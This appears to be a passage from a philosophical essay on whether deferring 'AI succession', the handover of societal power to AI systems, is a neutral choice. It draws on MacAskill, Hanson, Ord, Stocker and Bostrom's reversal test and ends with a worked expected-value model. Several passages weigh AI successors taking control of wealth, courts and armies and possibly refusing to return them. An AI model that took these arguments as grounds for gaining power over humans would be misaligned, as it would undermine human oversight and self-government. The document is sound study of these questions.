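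A deferral is more likely to erode if the rule covers only the training of new models and leaves people free to give existing ones more authority, or if a human signature is enough to satisfy it. It is less likely to erode if someone outside the companies measures who really makes the decisions. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes could help measure this, although their main task would be to check safety practices, not the distribution of power.

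Weakening a deferral could also help it last, as exemptions probably did for the whaling moratorium. A ban on AI succession might meet little resistance if companies and governments could hand most decisions to AI without breaking it. The ban could then stay in force for decades without doing much to keep humans in control.

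## If a deferral is likely to last, does it leave the question open?

People who want to defer AI succession usually say that they are not deciding it. In 2018 an interviewer asked the philosopher William MacAskill how to settle where societies ought to be going, and he answered that "the key thing is to punt it" and keep as many options open as possible. He reasoned that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so people today are probably making serious moral mistakes too. MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), a collection of early statements of the idea, also includes MacAskill's comparison with choosing a career. Anyone would think for at least a few minutes before committing to one, and he considered tens of thousands of years the equivalent for a civilisation that may last billions.

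The history of other restraints gives some reason to doubt that waiting is so neutral. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Supporters defend deferral as neutral because it keeps both succession and continued human rule possible.
2. Provisional restraints of this kind often outlast their stated term or condition.
3. Anyone who adopts a restraint expecting it to last has in effect chosen what it preserves.
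4. Deferring succession is therefore partly a choice for continued human rule.

### What a later generation could undo

A restraint can last a long time and still be reversible. New Jersey kept its nuclear law for 53 years and then repealed it. Succession probably could not be undone this way, because the successors would control the wealth, courts and armies and would have to agree to give them back. People who regretted a deferral in 2090 would face a hard political campaign, but they would still be able to campaign, which might not be possible after succession.

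This supports deferral, but not as a neutral choice. A deferral favours human rule, and its supporters can argue that this outcome is easier to correct. A deferral also settles the matter for everyone who lives and dies while it is in force.

A later generation might have the legal power to lift a deferral but lack the skill or the will. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay written as an exercise in finding what could go wrong, argues that a long halt could make people worse at thinking, because engineering and commerce reward accurate reasoning and teach habits that carry over into moral philosophy. Without economic growth, people would compete for shares of a fixed total, and moral argument would become a way of claiming a larger share. One of its examples is Japan's centuries of isolation, from which the author knows of no great advance.

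That is thin evidence, and the essay admits that it argues against a harsh version of the idea, in which growth stops. A rule that only kept AI systems from replacing humans would leave science and business running, so there would be little reason for people's thinking to get worse. A halt on AI development would do more damage, at least to the skills needed to judge AI.

The other danger is a catastrophe during the delay, which could end both human rule and the chance of a good successor. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Long reflection* places the reflection after humanity has eliminated existential risk (the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of its prospects) or reduced it to an acceptable level. A deferral of AI succession would have to begin before that. According to Stocker, Toby Ord put the chance of extinction this century at one in six. Part of that risk comes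 from AI, and a deferral might reduce that part, so not all of the figure counts against waiting. But a deferral would not reduce the risk of engineered pandemics, and people would face it for longer without whatever help stronger AI could give.

### How often is "often"?

The second premise is weaker than it sounds. Famous cases show that temporary restraints have become lasting several times, but not that they usually do. If a deferral on AI had a one-in-five chance of lasting, its supporters would be accepting that much risk of settling the question by accident. The risk is worth worrying about, but accepting it is very different from choosing human rule.

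Restraints also last for good reasons. The cloning bans remain partly because cloning is still dangerous. If people debated succession for fifty years and concluded that it would be wrong, the restraint would remain because the reflection had worked. Only restraints that outlived their reasons, such as the zero catch limits for plentiful whale stocks, support the objection, and there are fewer of those.

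The third premise is right that people are partly responsible for results they foresee. But the same reasoning applies to people who reject a deferral. If companies and governments kept handing decisions to AI systems, succession might happen without a deliberate decision, and anyone who foresaw that and opposed a deferral would have partly chosen it. The argument therefore shows that neither course is neutral, but not which one is better.

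Some supporters of a long delay do not claim to be neutral. A commenter on *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, wants to ban artificial general intelligence "for at least a very long time" and thinks there may never be a right time to build an AI more capable than humanity, unless it is a continuation of a human, such as an uploaded mind. *The Long (Self-)Correction* defends delay on the ground that humans are not ready for such technology, because they have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not realise how bad they are. People with these views could comfortably accept the argument's conclusion. It is a problem for those who say they are only waiting, but they could answer it by stating in advance what would persuade them to stop waiting.

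### Hanson's permanent regime

Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection might never end. He argues that many small choices by different people tend to push society in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to a change that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

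Meanwhile, people would get used to a static world, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could block the change. Hanson sees "a very real possibility that this regime could continue forever".

The best-supported claim here is that some states can veto an end to a deferral. A minority of governments can keep the whaling limits at zero, and any one of 26 states can block a change to the Antarctic mining ban. We can only guess whether such restraints will last forever, since none in this history is much more than fifty years old.

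Ord had already rejected a single world government in *The Precipice* (2020), the book Hanson was criticising. He warned that such a government could increase existential risk through global totalitarianism or by locking in bad values. He preferred the "bare minimum" of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, he described the reflection as a public conversation that people could join if they wished, while many others worked on other projects.

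That is much looser than the static world Hanson describes, but it does not fully answer him. Ord also wants humanity to be confident of its aims before it takes steps that could lock in its future, such as genetically improving human biology. During that wait, someone would have to restrain the people who didn't want to wait. Ord told Fitch that institutions designed never to fail even once might overreach "without us even recognizing it".

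A defender could narrow the rule further to forbid only irreversible changes and allow those that are merely expensive to undo. The line is often unclear, because enough money and cooperation could reverse almost anything short of extinction. It is clearer than usual for AI succession, since the successors might refuse to cooperate.

Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, and a deferral of AI succession could be one of these cases. Ordinary courts could enforce a law reserving high office for humans, whereas a worldwide halt on training would need inspectors in every country. His objection therefore applies much more strongly to a halt on development than to a rule about who holds power.

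MacAskill has since broadened his proposal. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, treats the long reflection as only one version of "viatopia", an intermediate state from which a society could reach a near-best future, whatever that turned out to be. He lists "preserving optionality" among the features such a state might need, along with enough stability that its structures "cannot be easily overturned". These two aims conflict, as the Antarctic negotiators discovered in 1991, because rules that are hard to overturn protect a fair debate but would also protect a restraint that the debate had shown to be mistaken.

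*Why Viatopia is Important* describes another of MacAskill's suggestions, a global constitutional convention that delegates would extend each time they found more to consider. This deferral would be easier to end than Hanson's regime because it would lapse unless renewed. But ending it would still depend on delegates being willing to stop looking for new considerations, and the members of the whaling commission were unwilling to do that.

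### Stocker's doubts about the answer

Hanson fears a reflection that nobody can end, but Stocker expects someone to break it early. If the first group to settle the galaxy would gain more than it lost by cutting the reflection short, it would have a reason to leave. Other groups would know this and see less point in waiting. Preventing this would take authoritarian institutions.

Both fears could be justified, because they concern authorities of different strength. A weak authority could not stop a determined country from building a successor. An authority strong enough to stop every country could also keep the restraint in place after the reasons for it had gone, and it would be hard to design one that could do the first but not the second.

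Stocker also doubts that there is a single answer. Classical and Christian ideals have proved irreconcilable over two thousand years, and even Athens and Sparta pursued goods that excluded each other. Ord allows for this possibility. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on his book, quotes him as saying that the aim is a final answer or, failing that, "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives". He discusses dividing the galaxies among different worldviews. Humans could then govern some worlds and AI systems others, so succession would not need a single yes or no. MacAskill has suggested a similar division but admits that nobody knows whether people could enforce it.

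The harder problem is that a long deferral may bias the people who do the reflecting. Stocker suggests that Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, and that the philosophers of a long reflection might defend their own society just as blindly. A society that had kept AI systems subordinate for a century would have a strong interest in concluding that this was right.

In MacAskill's early version, AI systems would supply arguments while humans kept the final judgement, which humans might gradually hand over during a very long period. He thought it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell AI systems to work out what was right and then do it. Humans would therefore have a conflict of interest, because they would be deciding whether humans should remain in charge. Letting AI systems decide would create the same conflict for them, and a deferral at least begins with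 judges whose values people already know something about.

### The reversal test

Perhaps people favour human rule simply because it is what they have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposed a way to detect this status quo bias, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser had measured with questionnaires. It also cites a study in which about 60 percent of Californian electricity customers with reliable service chose to keep it, as did about 58 percent of those with a cheaper, less reliable service.

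The reversal test applies to anything that can vary by degrees. Anyone who thinks that both increasing and decreasing a quantity would be bad should explain why the present level is best, since few of the possible levels could be. Bostrom and Ord used the example of human intelligence. Most people who oppose raising it would also oppose lowering it, and few can explain why today's average is right.

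For succession, the quantity might be the share of important decisions that AI systems make. Some opponents of a larger share would prefer a smaller one than today's, so they pass the test. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel passes it similarly, because he opposes genetic enhancement and also seems to want parents to have less influence over their children than they do now. Someone who wants to keep the share at its present level would need to explain why both a larger and a smaller share would be worse.

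Risk is the obvious explanation for favouring human rule, but Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. They add that people imagine losses more easily than gains. They picture a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are without being able to foresee literature or music. The example also fits succession, because *Australopithecus* died out. Someone who thinks morality is about benefiting people who already exist, or will exist anyway, could say that the tribe had no duty to make way for better successors. Bostrom and Ord discuss that view, which would be a principled reason to favour human rule.

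Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test, which can be adapted to AI. Suppose pollution slightly damaged everyone's judgement, and governments let reliable AI systems make some decisions to compensate. Years later the pollution clears and people recover. If it would be a mistake to take the decisions back, there is a strong case for handing them over even without the pollution. Many people would want them back anyway, because they value governing themselves as well as being governed well. The test cannot show that this preference is a bias, because Bostrom and Ord consider only consequences and set aside moral constraints of that kind.

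The test is also less decisive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, because the best level is more likely to fall somewhere in the middle of a wide range. Succession would be about as large as a change could be. The test also concerns only whether a change would be good, and a supporter of deferral can agree that it might be and still want to know more before doing something irreversible. The test works best against someone who would refuse succession whatever the evidence and cannot say why.

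### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to weigh the risk that a deferral becomes permanent against the benefit of waiting. Let continued human rule be worth 0, a good successor +*G* and a bad one −*B*, and let *g* be the chance that the successor would be good.

Going ahead now is worth *gG* − (1 − *g*)*B* on average. Now suppose that a deferral hardens with chance *h*, which leaves humans in charge for good and is worth 0. Otherwise people find the right answer, accept a good successor and refuse a bad one. Deferral is then worth (1 − *h*)*gG*, and it beats going ahead when

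*h* < (1 − *g*)*B* / (*gG*).

If *g* is 0.6 and a bad successor would be as bad as a good one would be good (*B* = *G*), the limit is about 0.67, so deferring is better unless the chance of hardening is higher than that. If a bad successor would be only a quarter as bad (*B* = *G*/4), the limit falls to about 0.17, so even a modest risk of hardening favours going ahead.

If *B* were twice *G*, the limit would be above 1, so deferral would be the better choice even if it were certain to become permanent. In this model, deferral is also never worse than a permanent ban, which is worth 0.

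The model assumes that reflection always finds the right answer, that nothing goes wrong during the delay, and that nothing is lost by waiting. The first assumption is optimistic, since *The Long (Self-)Correction* describes a process that "may or may not end up succeeding". Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change to the example | Limit on *h* if *B* = *G* | Limit on *h* if *B* = *G*/4 |
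|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Reflection is right nine times in ten | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 10 percent chance during the delay of a catastrophe as bad as a bad successor | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Chance of a good successor is 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

If reflection reached the right answer only eight times in ten and *B* were a quarter of *G*, going ahead would be better even if the deferral were certain to end. MacAskill argues that even a million years of waiting is very little compared with the trillions of years that may follow. That is reasonable for a civilisation, but it doesn't help people alive now who might have gained from a good successor.

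Estimating *h* from the historical record would probably overstate it. Hardening is a loss only if succession would have been good, so *h* should be the chance that a restraint stays in force even in that case. Restraints that lasted because the activity was still dangerous or useless do not count towards it. Barnett's estimate is not a substitute for *h* either, because it does not measure hardening.

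The ratio of *B* to *G* matters as much as *h*. It depends on how well humans would do if they stayed in charge, because the example measures both successors against that outcome. Someone who expects humanity to flourish will think a good successor adds little and a bad one destroys a great deal, so they should defer even if the restraint is very likely to harden. Someone who expects humanity to waste its future should be much less willing to wait. They disagree about what makes a future good, which is one of the questions the delay is supposed to give people time to answer.
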